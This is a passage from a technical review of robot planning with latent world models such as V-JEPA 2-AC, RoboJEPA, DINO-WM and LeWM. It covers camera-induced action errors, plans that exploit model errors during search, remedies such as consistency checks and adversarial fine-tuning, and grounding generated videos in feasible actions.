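They also ran the same arm movement with the gripper open and closed. The model correctly predicted that the cup would move with the closed gripper and stay on the table when the gripper was open. Terver and colleagues ran a similar test on their own model and judged its predictions better than V-JEPA 2-AC's. Both tests are selected examples, so they don't show how often a predicted cup moves when it shouldn't.

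### The camera and the direction of movement

The camera causes a more serious error. An action such as "5 cm along the x-axis" is defined relative to the robot's base, which is often out of view, so the model has to infer which direction in the image corresponds to the x-axis. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well, and used it for all the experiments. They had also trained the model only on video from Droid's left-hand cameras, because adding the right-hand ones without giving the model the camera's position made its performance worse.

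To measure the problem, the researchers moved the camera around the table, from about 35 to 85 degrees as measured from the robot's base. At each position, the robot made 200 random horizontal movements. For each pair of images before and after a movement, the researchers searched for the action that best explained the change according to the model, then compared it with the real action. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. Most of the error was a rotation, and its angle changed almost linearly with the camera's position.

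Suppose the model's directions are off by 30 degrees and the goal is 10 cm away. After moving 10 cm, the arm is 5.2 cm from the goal. It replans before each of the next two steps, which bring it to 2.7 cm and then 1.4 cm away. Replanning therefore works well for reaching despite this error. With a 60-degree error, the arm would end each step as far from the goal as it began. Grasping is harder even at 30 degrees, since a sideways error of a centimetre can knock over a cup.

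Because the error is mostly a rotation, the robot could make some random movements to estimate the angle, then rotate every later action to correct for it. Assran and colleagues suggest this calibration but didn't use it in their experiments.

### Better representations and longer predictions

In V-JEPA 2's first training stage, the loss applied only to hidden blocks, so the vectors for visible blocks didn't have to describe what was at their own location. For V-JEPA 2.1, Mur-Labadia and colleagues extended the loss to visible blocks and made several other changes, including a larger encoder. In a test of estimating depth from one image, the error fell from 0.64 to 0.31.

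They then repeated the robot experiments with a cup, using a predictor of the same size:

| Encoder | Steps ahead | Time per action | Grasp | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 | 3 seconds | 60% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1 | 3 seconds | 70% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 8 | 14 seconds | 80% | 80% |

The drop in planning time from 16 seconds to 3 came from a faster graphics card. The reported 20-point improvement in grasping is two more successes in 10 trials, so it could be luck. Planning further ahead made V-JEPA 2 perform worse but did not hurt V-JEPA 2.1. V-JEPA 2.1's remaining failures came mostly from the gripper, which closed too early or opened slightly while carrying the cup.

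Terver and colleagues varied the parts of such planners one at a time, mainly in simulation and on recorded robot data. CEM with squared distance worked best overall, and squared distance consistently beat the L1 distance that V-JEPA 2-AC uses. On robot data, the best predictors were trained on rollouts of up to six steps. Training on longer rollouts made the first prediction slightly less accurate but slowed the growth of later errors. Image encoders from the DINO family beat V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, probably because they separate objects more sharply.

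Their best model scored 48.2 on a measure of how closely planned actions match recorded ones, against 42.9 for the retrained V-JEPA 2-AC. In a simulated kitchen, it succeeded in 25% of reaching trials, compared with 16% for V-JEPA 2-AC, and in 31% of trials placing objects, compared with 33%. These kitchen differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Terver and colleagues note that a model can predict long action sequences faithfully and still fail at planning.

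*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* proposes S-JEPA, which replaces the latent distance with a score for how likely the goal is to follow from a plan, computed without a step-by-step rollout. The ordinary latent distance is a special case of this score, at the highest noise level.

### RoboJEPA and single goal images

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate images and gave the planner one image of the final state. They kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder frozen and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The robot used for planning had one camera on its wrist and another beside the robot.

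When given only a single goal image, the planner must predict several steps ahead. Training on two-step rollouts, as for V-JEPA 2-AC, was not enough. On a simulated task with an obstacle between the gripper and its goal, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with 1 billion. When Zholus and colleagues used ten-step rollouts and sharper images in the final phase of training, performance rose consistently with training compute. Smaller models still tended to get stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle.

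In another test, the arm had to push an object and end in the same pose it started in, so the goal image gave no hint about where the arm should go. Models began to succeed only after about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly 100 times as many as simple arm movements required. The test was lenient, since any movement of the object toward its target counted as success.

On a real Franka arm, Zholus and colleagues also ran two well-known policies, π0-FAST and π0.5, which take their goals as text.

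| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | One image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One image | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The policies' low scores on lifting may reflect how rarely the word "lift" appears in their training data, so these results don't directly compare planning with policies. RoboJEPA's 27% on pick-and-place is more informative. V-JEPA 2-AC reached 65% to 80% with a much smaller predictor and far less data, but it was given three images per task. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that much of V-JEPA 2-AC's success came from the intermediate images.

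More compute alone may not close it. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the prediction errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters:

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the training compute, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. The curve closely predicted the errors of the two largest models. Those errors were already near E, so further progress probably needs more varied robot data.

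Larger models did control the gripper better. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it accidentally and dropped the object. Decoded predictions from the small models also blurred the contact between gripper and object. The clearer images from large models should be interpreted with some caution, because RoboJEPA's decoder is itself a generative model and generates three of every four frames on its own.

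### Scenes where little of the frame moves

V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder was never trained on the robot's actions, so it may not retain everything the planner needs. Training an encoder together with its predictor doesn't guarantee that it will, either. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined LeWM, a small model trained this way. It solved 98% of trials on Push-T but only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM, their own benchmark with several small objects.

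Under random actions, only 0.37% of the SLIM image changed per prediction step, compared with 0.64% on Push-T. The pusher rarely hit anything, so the encoder could omit both the pusher and the objects and still predict the next representation well. All candidate actions then had nearly the same predicted result, so CEM had little basis for choosing among them. This failure differs from model exploitation and is similar to what *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls "physical representation laziness".

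Strohm and colleagues added an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains the representations of neighbouring frames to encode the action between them. Success rose to 35% overall. It was 99% on moving the pusher to a zone, but only 16% on the harder pushing tasks and 0% on the hardest. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, success was 5% without this loss and 16% with it, so general visual pretraining alone was not enough.

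The added loss may still miss objects that the robot isn't touching. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also trains the representations to encode the measured physical state. Across four simulated tasks, success rates were higher than with the inverse-dynamics loss alone, for example 98% instead of 83% on Push-T. The planner doesn't need these measurements, but training does, and they are much easier to get from a simulator than from a real kitchen.

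Strohm and colleagues also tried goals in words, using a small network to translate a sentence into a goal representation without changing the world model. This worked for 84% of navigation tasks, but on the medium and hard pushing tasks a single sentence such as "push the purple object to the blue zone" succeeded only 4% of the time. Using a sentence for each stage of the push raised this to 25%. With goal images, using one for each stage instead of only the final image also raised the planner's success rate, from 27% to 62% on the medium tasks and from 16% to 55% on the hard ones.

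## DINO-WM and LeWM, plans that succeed only in the model

When a real robot fails to grasp a cup, researchers usually can't tell whether the planner exploited an error in its world model, because they can't restore the scene exactly and try the planner's other candidate plans. Tian and colleagues tested three small latent world models in simulators, where this is easy, and ran the planner's current plan after every round of its search. On one task, searching beyond the first 11 rounds kept lowering the predicted cost of the plans but made them fail more often.

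### Three small world models

Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM, their small predictor of DINOv2 image features, on six simulated tasks, including steering a ball through a maze, pushing a T-shaped block and rearranging a rope. The datasets are small. The one for Wall, in which an agent must find the door between two rooms, has 1,920 random trajectories of 50 steps each. Success on Push-T, the block-pushing task, rose from 8% with 200 trajectories to 92% with 18,500. In a variant with block shapes not in the training data, success was only 34%.

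Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced LeWM, which has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. Its encoder and predictor learn together from pixels, with two terms in the loss:

loss = prediction error + 0.1 × deviation from a bell-shaped spread

The second term prevents representation collapse. LeWM compresses an image into 192 numbers, while DINO-WM uses about 75,000, so LeWM plans up to 48 times faster, in under a second. It beat DINO-WM on Push-T and on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, and also did worse on TwoRoom, a simple navigation task similar to Wall.

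Terver and colleagues call this whole family of planners JEPA-WM, but here the name refers to the models they released. For simulated tasks, these models combine a small DINOv2 encoder with a six-layer predictor that also receives the agent's measured position. In the team's own tests, JEPA-WM reached 79% on Wall and DINO-WM reached 64%.

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, all three models predict one new state for every block of five actions, which matters for checking their plans.

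### Running the plan after every round of search

A benchmark normally executes only the planner's final plan. Tian and colleagues instead ran the plan from each of CEM's 30 rounds, all from the same starting state and without replanning. For each plan, they recorded the predicted cost and the true cost, which is computed with the same formula but from the image the simulator actually produces.

| Task and model | Problems | Success at the best round | Success after 30 rounds |
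|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 148 | 56% (round 11) | 39% |
| Cube, LeWM | 200 | 68% | 64% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 200 | 80% | 77% |

The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on these tasks. On Wall, the true cost also fell until round 11, but then it rose. Doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success on Wall to 28%. In one Wall problem, the plan from round 10 took the agent to the goal. The model predicted that the plan from round 30 would also reach it, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

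Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall to compare differences in predicted cost with differences in true cost. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. Early candidates differ a lot in quality, so selecting those with the lowest predicted cost mostly selects good plans. Once the search has narrowed to similar plans, more of the remaining difference comes from the model's errors, and the same rule mostly favours plans whose cost the model underestimates.

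### The adversarial rate

A falling success rate can hide how many plans the search ruins, because later rounds also solve new problems. Tian and colleagues therefore count individual problems:

adversarial rate = problems solved at some round but failed by the final plan / problems solved at some round

On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52%).

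They also tested MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a planner similar to CEM. When CEM refits its sampling distribution, it weights the best candidates equally, whereas MPPI gives more weight to candidates with lower predicted cost.

Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven had adversarial rates from 14% to 68%, and six had rates of 8% or less. DINO-WM with MPPI on Wall had the highest rate. The high group includes all three models and both planners, so the effect isn't limited to CEM or DINO-WM. But the lowest rate in the high group comes from 15 lost problems out of 104, and the highest in the low group from 15 out of 178, so a different sample of problems could move either combination into the other group.

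The rate may also include some luck. A plan that ends near the goal by chance in one of 30 rounds counts as a solution, and the planner is then marked as failing if it doesn't keep that plan. On Cube, the final plan failed 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, although total success was only about eight problems below its best. Tian and colleagues point out that the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in every case they could compare, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube. This is weak evidence that the search is selecting plans for which the model's predictions are wrong, since a longer search nearly always lowers the predicted cost. The rising true cost on Wall and the weaker link between predicted and true differences are better evidence.

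### Why the model's own scores miss these failures

An obvious remedy would be to detect bad plans before executing them. Tian and colleagues measured how well various scores detect them by computing each score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Perfect detection gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

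| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the predicted states, and the planner chose its actions to make the predicted final state match the goal. Successful and adversarial plans are therefore both predicted to end in a normal-looking state at the goal. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as real frames are, and on Cube 95% did. A filter that looks for strange final images would miss nearly all adversarial plans.

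LeWM can detect some impossible events, but only after they happen. Maes and colleagues edited recordings so that an object teleported, and the model's prediction error jumped in all three environments they tested. A sudden change of colour had a smaller effect. The test compares the model's prediction with the frame that followed. That frame doesn't exist yet during planning, so the test can reveal a bad plan only once the robot has started to carry it out.

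### Large actions and a labelling error

Some adversarial plans contain actions larger than any in the training data. To rule these out, Tian and colleagues clipped every sampled action to the training range. Assran and colleagues had similarly limited the size of V-JEPA 2-AC's movements.

| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial rate, CEM | 52% | 16% | 7% |
| Adversarial rate with clipping | 37% | 16% | 1% |
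| Success, CEM | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Success with clipping | 52% | 61% | 70% |

Clipping helped on Wall but didn't lower the adversarial rate on Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range. The adversarial plans on Cube combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. On TwoRoom, clipping nearly eliminated lost solutions but also reduced the number of problems that the final plan solved, so a low adversarial rate doesn't make a planner good.

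The rate was highest on Wall, which Tian and colleagues traced to an error in the released training data. DINO-WM receives the agent's recorded position along with each image. In the images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the recorded position changes by only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contain the same mistake.

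In a simplified example that considers only position, the goal is 10 units away. Actions that add up to 5 would take the agent there, but the model predicts that it will move only 5 units. The planner therefore doubles the actions. The predicted position now matches the goal, but the real agent travels 20 units or runs into the wall.

Fine-tuning DINO-WM on corrected positions raised the final plan's success from 39% to 82% and lowered the adversarial rate to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original labels didn't help much, with 42% success on 50 problems compared with 84% for the corrected labels. So most of the headline effect on Wall comes from one mistake in the data. The finding is still relevant because large robot datasets surely contain mistakes too, and neither the validation error nor the predicted cost revealed this one. But Wall is a poor guide to how often CEM would choose plans that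 succeed only in the model if the model were trained on clean data.

The same mistake may affect more of the results. Terver and colleagues trained on the Wall data that Zhou and colleagues released. Four of the seven combinations with high adversarial rates involve Wall. The other three are LeWM on Cube with each planner and LeWM on Reacher with CEM, which had a rate of 47%. Tian and colleagues don't report a similar data error for these three.

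### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues propose a method, the round-trip check, for steering the search away from adversarial plans. A plan contains both actions and predicted states, and these should agree. If the planned action is a long move to the right, the predicted states should show the agent moving that far. A small inverse-dynamics model estimates the action that would connect each pair of neighbouring predicted states. The planner then penalises any difference between this estimate and the planned action.

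The difficulty is that each predicted step covers five actions. Away from the walls, the agent's movement on Wall simply adds up:

position after the block = position before + 2 × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅)

The blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0, 1, 0) all sum to 5, so they lead to the same place. A network given only the states before and after can recover the sum, but not which block the agent used.

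A network that has to guess the five actions separately does best by guessing their average. Its squared error then has two parts:

total error = (difference between the sums)² / 5 + error in how the actions vary within the block

The first part shows whether the plan matches the prediction. The second part remains even for a perfectly good plan, because the states don't contain the missing information. In an invented example, the predicted states show a movement that corresponds to a sum of 5, so the network guesses (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for both of these plans:

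| Planned block | Planned sum | Error over single actions | Squared difference of sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan: 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Adversarial plan: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

Comparing single actions makes the good plan look slightly worse, because its actions are uneven. Comparing the sums correctly penalises only the adversarial plan.

The inverse-dynamics model learns the sums from pairs of real frames in the world model's training data. During planning, the check averages the squared difference over all blocks in the plan and adds it to the cost:

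new cost = predicted cost + λ × average mismatch

λ depends on how much the costs and mismatches vary among the current candidates, so the penalty keeps a similar influence throughout the search. One number, β, sets its overall strength.

The check doesn't have to identify adversarial plans reliably. It only has to change the ranking, which happens when

λ × (mismatch of the adversarial plan − mismatch of the good plan) > predicted cost of the good plan − predicted cost of the adversarial plan

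In the example, the mismatch is 0 for the good plan and 25 for the adversarial one. If their predicted costs are 0.5 and 0.1, any λ above 0.016 gives the good plan the lower total cost. If the adversarial plan's actions agree with its predicted states, the two mismatches are equal and the check can't help at any λ.

The network trains in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time. The world model stays unchanged.

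### Gains and limits of the round-trip check

Tian and colleagues tested the check on all 13 combinations, executing the final plan without replanning.

| Model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
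| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

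Success rose in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, and five of these gains were statistically significant. On Wall with DINO-WM, the check came close to the 82% success rate of the model with corrected labels, without using those labels. Stopping CEM at its best round gave only 56% there, and penalising plans on which five separately trained predictors disagreed gave only 61%.

In the low group, the check lowered success in five of six combinations, most of all for JEPA-WM on Push-T, so it is not a safe default. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first, which they say takes about 50 problems, and skipping the check for planners with low rates. They also chose β from four values using about 50 separate problems per task. Both steps require executing many plans from known starting states, which is quick in a simulator but slow on a robot.

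The target also requires actions whose effects can be added together. On Reacher, the actions are forces at the joints, and the effect of a force depends on how the arm is already moving. This may be why success on Reacher rose by only four points despite the high adversarial rate.

The check adds a second learned network, which the search could also exploit. A result on Wall suggests that it does. Success with the check dropped from 76% to 65% when CEM ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, though that is still far better than the 28% without the check. On Cube, the longer search did no harm.

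### ACID and the choice of target

In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) introduced the idea of reading actions back from a plan. Their method infers the action behind each predicted transition and adds its difference from the planned action to the objective that the planner minimizes. They report consistent improvements across four world models and six tasks, including soft-object handling and visual navigation. ACID also matched the ordinary planner's accuracy with substantially less planning compute, so a consistency check can reduce the search as well as correct it.

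ACID and the round-trip check have the same target if the model predicts a state after every action, but different targets if one prediction spans several actions. On TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues found that a network given only the states before and after several actions could explain 96% of the variation in the summed action, but predicted the individual actions no better than their average would.

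The final plan succeeded in 64% of Wall problems with single actions as the target and 76% with sums. On Cube, the success rates were 71% and 79%. When the agent could replan on Wall, the single-action target lowered success from 88% to 76%, probably because it penalised good plans for uneven actions. Tian and colleagues used their own network for this comparison, so it tests ACID's target but not the complete method. Giving both targets the same weight didn't close the gap.

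### Training the model on its worst errors

The check does not correct the world model's errors. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce these errors by fine-tuning DINO-WM. They focused mainly on planning by gradient descent, which is much faster than CEM but tends to produce plans that fail outside the model.

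Their method, adversarial world modeling, starts with a recorded state, the action that followed and the next state. It computes the small change to the state and action that would most increase the model's prediction error, applies it, and trains the model to still predict the recorded next state. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes, so the predicted cost varies more smoothly as the planner adjusts the actions. The method doesn't need a simulator, but it assumes that the small change shouldn't affect the outcome. If a slightly different push would topple a block, the training would teach the model to predict the same outcome for both pushes. Agrawal and colleagues also found that changes that are too large make planning worse.

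The table shows success rates with replanning:

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | Gradient descent, fine-tuned model | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | 76% | 66% |

Planning with the fine-tuned model took about a tenth as long as CEM. Agrawal and colleagues also tested it on recordings of human movement, where the planner had to choose 48 numbers per step to reach a target body pose. Gradient descent did better than CEM on the longest plans, but no robot or person carried them out.

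They compared this with a more obvious remedy, running the planner's own plans in a simulator and adding the real outcomes to the training data. This gives the model examples of the unusual situations that the planner seeks out. It raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88% but made no difference on Push-T or Wall. They conclude that missing data may not be the main cause for gradient descent, and that the roughness of the predicted cost matters more. Tian and colleagues' results suggest instead that the training data are at fault, at least for CEM on Wall, where correcting the labels was enough. The two findings are compatible, because the planners search differently and a model can have both faults, but neither group tried the other's remedy.

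### Ranking plans without refining them

Another option is to keep the model but stop using it to improve plans. Liu and colleagues executed sets of eight candidate plans from the same state in a simulated maze and checked whether H-JEPA, a frozen world model from earlier work, could pick the best one. A random choice would be right 12.5% of the time. Among action sequences from the training data, the model picked the best 27% of the time. Among plans that long gradient searches had already optimised against the model, it did so only 12% of the time, about the same as chance.

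CriticJEPA therefore trains a separate generator on recorded trajectories to propose actions that lead from one state toward another. The world model only ranks the proposals. Choosing among 100 of them gave a true error of 20.2, compared with 22.8 for gradient search at the best point tested. A short refinement can follow, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal. The world model ranked recorded actions best when they were used directly as proposals, but the selected ones had a true error of 30.1 because the recordings matched the current state without leading toward the goal.

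### How robust CEM is

Some researchers consider CEM fairly resistant to a model's errors. On 50 PointMaze problems, Agrawal and colleagues found that the gap between true and predicted cost grew as gradient descent continued but was almost zero with CEM. One plausible reason is that CEM returns the average of many good candidates. If a model error makes only a narrow range of actions look good, few samples land in that range, whereas gradient descent can follow the slope into it.

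This agrees with Tian and colleagues, who found an adversarial rate of 0% for DINO-WM with CEM on PointMaze, but there is disagreement about how far the result generalises. On Wall, the model underestimated every movement, so its error covered a wide range of actions, and averaging does not protect against that.

Better search can also help. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tested iCEM, a variant of CEM that returns the candidate with the lowest predicted cost from any round and uses no more rollouts than ordinary CEM. On a pushing task, it raised the score for full success from 62 to 71 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 78 with JEPA-WM. Because iCEM selects more strictly on predicted cost, it should have lowered the scores if the model's errors dominated. A stronger search finds better plans where the model ranks them well, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding that both models had low adversarial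 rates on Push-T.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that weak search causes many failures. It examined 135 reported failures of DINO-WM, JEPA-WMs and DDP-WM. A version of CEM better matched to how the models are trained avoided 74 of them (55%) with the same models, cost functions and search budgets. The paper attributes these 74 failures to search error. The new results show that the models were good enough to support successful plans, but they don't rule out that the original planner was exploiting model errors, because changing which actions CEM samples can both help it find good plans and keep it away from actions that the model mispredicts.

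Replanning is the other main defence, and Terver and colleagues cite it as a source of robustness. Tian and colleagues' results support this on Wall, where replanning raised CEM's success to 88%, close to the 89% with the round-trip check. But the released procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse, so part of the protection comes from searching less. The check still raised the first plan's success from 54% to 66%.

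On Cube, LeWM succeeded in 70% of problems with replanning alone, and adding the check raised this to 81%. An arm that drops the cube in the wrong place has only one plan left in which to recover, while an agent on Wall can usually turn around.

Some failures under replanning occur instead because the planner scores plans by a state that the agent doesn't reach before planning again. The planner may look 25 actions ahead and score only the predicted final state, but execute only the first part of the plan. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the predicted state at the next replanning point repaired LeWM-style planners on Push-T and TwoRoom.

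## Correcting generated video plans that cannot be carried out

Methods such as UniPi generate a video of the goal being reached, which the robot then tries to reproduce. Unlike DINO-WM's planners, which search over actions the agent can at least attempt, a video generator may show something that no action would cause. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) lists errors in which objects slide before anything touches them, pass through each other or defy gravity, and describes systematic checks for such errors as an open problem. Researchers have tried training generators to make fewer of these errors, and using a second, action-conditioned model to find feasible actions whose results stay close to the video.

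### Large Video Planner's training data

In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked on the generator. They further trained Wan 2.1, an open video model with 14 billion parameters, on 1.4 million short clips of people and robots handling objects. About three-quarters of the clips come from four robot datasets, and the rest show human hands. Robots usually move more slowly than people, so the team adjusted the robot clips to match human speed. Gemini wrote captions that describe the action instead of the scenery.

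They also removed failed robot attempts. Doing so can make a world model predict success too often, but that matters less here because this generator only has to depict success, not predict the results of bad actions. Removing failures probably still makes the generator more likely to show success when the task is impossible.

To keep the video consistent with the camera image, Large Video Planner applies guidance to the starting frames as well as the text. UniSim used the same kind of guidance for actions.

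### Turning a generated hand into robot motion

In most of the robot tests, the generated video shows a human hand doing the task. One network estimates the hand's pose in each frame, and another estimates depth and camera movement. Together, these estimates give the hand's path in three dimensions. Software then converts the finger poses into joint angles for a robotic hand and calculates how the robot's arm must move to follow the human wrist. A two-finger gripper can't copy five fingers, so a separate network proposes its grasp, and the hand's motion in the video determines when it closes.

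As with UniPi, none of these steps checks whether the object would move as the video shows, and the robot follows the whole path without looking again. Replanning would be slow because generating one video takes several minutes on a single graphics card.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

For the test, volunteers photographed everyday scenes and proposed short tasks, such as tearing off tape or flushing a toilet. Other people removed poor photographs and ordinary tabletop tasks, leaving 100 tasks. Each model generated four videos per task, and independent annotators scored them.

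| Share of videos with | Large Video Planner | Wan 2.1 | Hunyuan | Cosmos-Predict 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct contact with the object | 87.3% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 45.3% |
| The goal reached in the last frame | 63.2% | 47.0% | 27.3% | 11.9% |
| Both, with plausible motion | 59.3% | 39.3% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| No noticeable physical flaw either | 44.0% | 20.5% | 7.2% | 2.5% |

The difference between the second and third rows shows that a video's last frame alone can be misleading. About half of Hunyuan's videos that ended at the goal got there through wrong contact or implausible motion, as did one in six of Wan's and one in sixteen of Large Video Planner's.

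On a Franka arm with a gripper, Large Video Planner succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts at four ordinary tasks, compared with 5 for π0 and none for OpenVLA, two policies that map images and instructions to actions. With unfamiliar objects or scenes, it succeeded in 13 of 40, compared with 1 for π0 and none for OpenVLA. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune either policy. A humanoid robot with a five-fingered hand succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts, including 6 of 10 at opening a door and 2 of 10 at opening a box. These rates are low for practical use, but the range of tasks is much wider than in the goal-image experiments with V-JEPA 2-AC.

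Chen and colleagues attribute some failures to errors in reconstructing the hand, but don't report how many came from impossible videos. Results from a later system, VERA, give some indication (*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies*, 2026). VERA adapts the same generator, replans from new camera images and uses an inverse-dynamics model built on predictions of how each action would move each pixel. It succeeded in 60% of basic tasks on a real arm. In the failed runs, the generated videos consistently showed the task being completed, and the usual problem was translating them into actions. However, a video that looks right can still show a grip that would slip.

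### Fitting a video to a world model

Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, try to correct errors in the generated video. Their method, GVP-WM, gives Wan2.1 the current image as the first frame and the goal image as the last, and Wan2.1 generates the frames in between. The video therefore always ends at the goal, and any mistakes are in the steps leading to it.

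DINO-WM's encoder then turns the frames into latent states. GVP-WM adjusts the actions and the intermediate states together, a technique called collocation, whereas CEM chooses only the actions and the world model computes the states that follow. The states start as copies of the video's states and the actions start at zero, so at first the actions don't produce the states.

The method looks for states and actions that minimise

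λᵥ × sum of distances from the video + λ_g × distance from the goal + λᵣ × sum of squared actions

subject to two conditions: every state must equal DINO-WM's prediction from the preceding states and actions, and every action must stay within set limits.

The first term keeps the plan close to the video. It compares only the directions of the latent vectors, because generated frames can produce vectors of unusual length. Using ordinary squared distance instead lowered success on Push-T from 82% to 64%. The second term makes the final state match the goal image, and the third discourages large actions. On Push-T, the weights are 1 for the video term, 10 for the goal term and 0.05 for the action term, which increases to 0.1 on longer problems.

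GVP-WM enforces DINO-WM's predictions gradually. At each step t, it measures

gapₜ = next state − DINO-WM's prediction of it

and adds this penalty to the objective:

sum over steps of (mₜ · gapₜ + ρ/2 × ‖gapₜ‖²)

On Push-T, ρ starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 after every 25 gradient steps, up to a maximum. The multiplier mₜ also grows wherever a gap persists. Early in the search, the states can stay near the video even if no action leads to them, but the growing penalty later forces them to match the world model's predictions.

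In a simplified version of the cup example, the cup starts at 0 cm, the goal is at 6 cm, and each of two pushes can move the cup at most 4 cm. The video shows the cup still at 0 cm after the first push and at 6 cm after the second, which is further than one push can move it. The table uses plain squared distances, with weights of 1 for the video and 10 for the goal, and leaves out the penalty on actions.

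| Plan | Pushes | Cup after push 1 | Cup at the end | Video cost | Goal cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the video's middle frame | 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ignore the video | 2, 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Best compromise | 1.8, 4 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 3.24 | 0.4 | 3.64 |

The best compromise removes the jump, but the impossible frame still pulls the cup 2 mm short of the goal.

After this optimisation, GVP-WM can also sample 500 variations of the actions, run each through DINO-WM and keep the one predicted to end nearest the goal. The agent executes the first action, observes the result and plans again with the same video.

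### Push-T and Wall

Ziakas and colleagues tested GVP-WM on 50 problems per setting, with goals that an expert had reached in 25, 50 or 80 steps. They generated videos with Wan2.1, both as released and after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations of the task. As an upper bound, they replaced the generated video with a recording of the expert's solution. They compared GVP-WM with CEM and gradient descent, which used the same DINO-WM model but no video, and with a UniPi-style inverse-dynamics model that followed the video directly.

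| Method | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 | Push-T, 80 | Wall, 25 | Wall, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, no video | 74% | 28% | 6% | 92% | 74% |
| Gradient descent, no video | 32% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| UniPi, released generator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| UniPi, adapted generator | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 18% |
| UniPi, expert video | 52% | 18% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| GVP-WM, released generator | 56% | 12% | 4% | 86% | 76% |
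| GVP-WM, adapted generator | 80% | 30% | 6% | 94% | 90% |
| GVP-WM, expert video | 98% | 72% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

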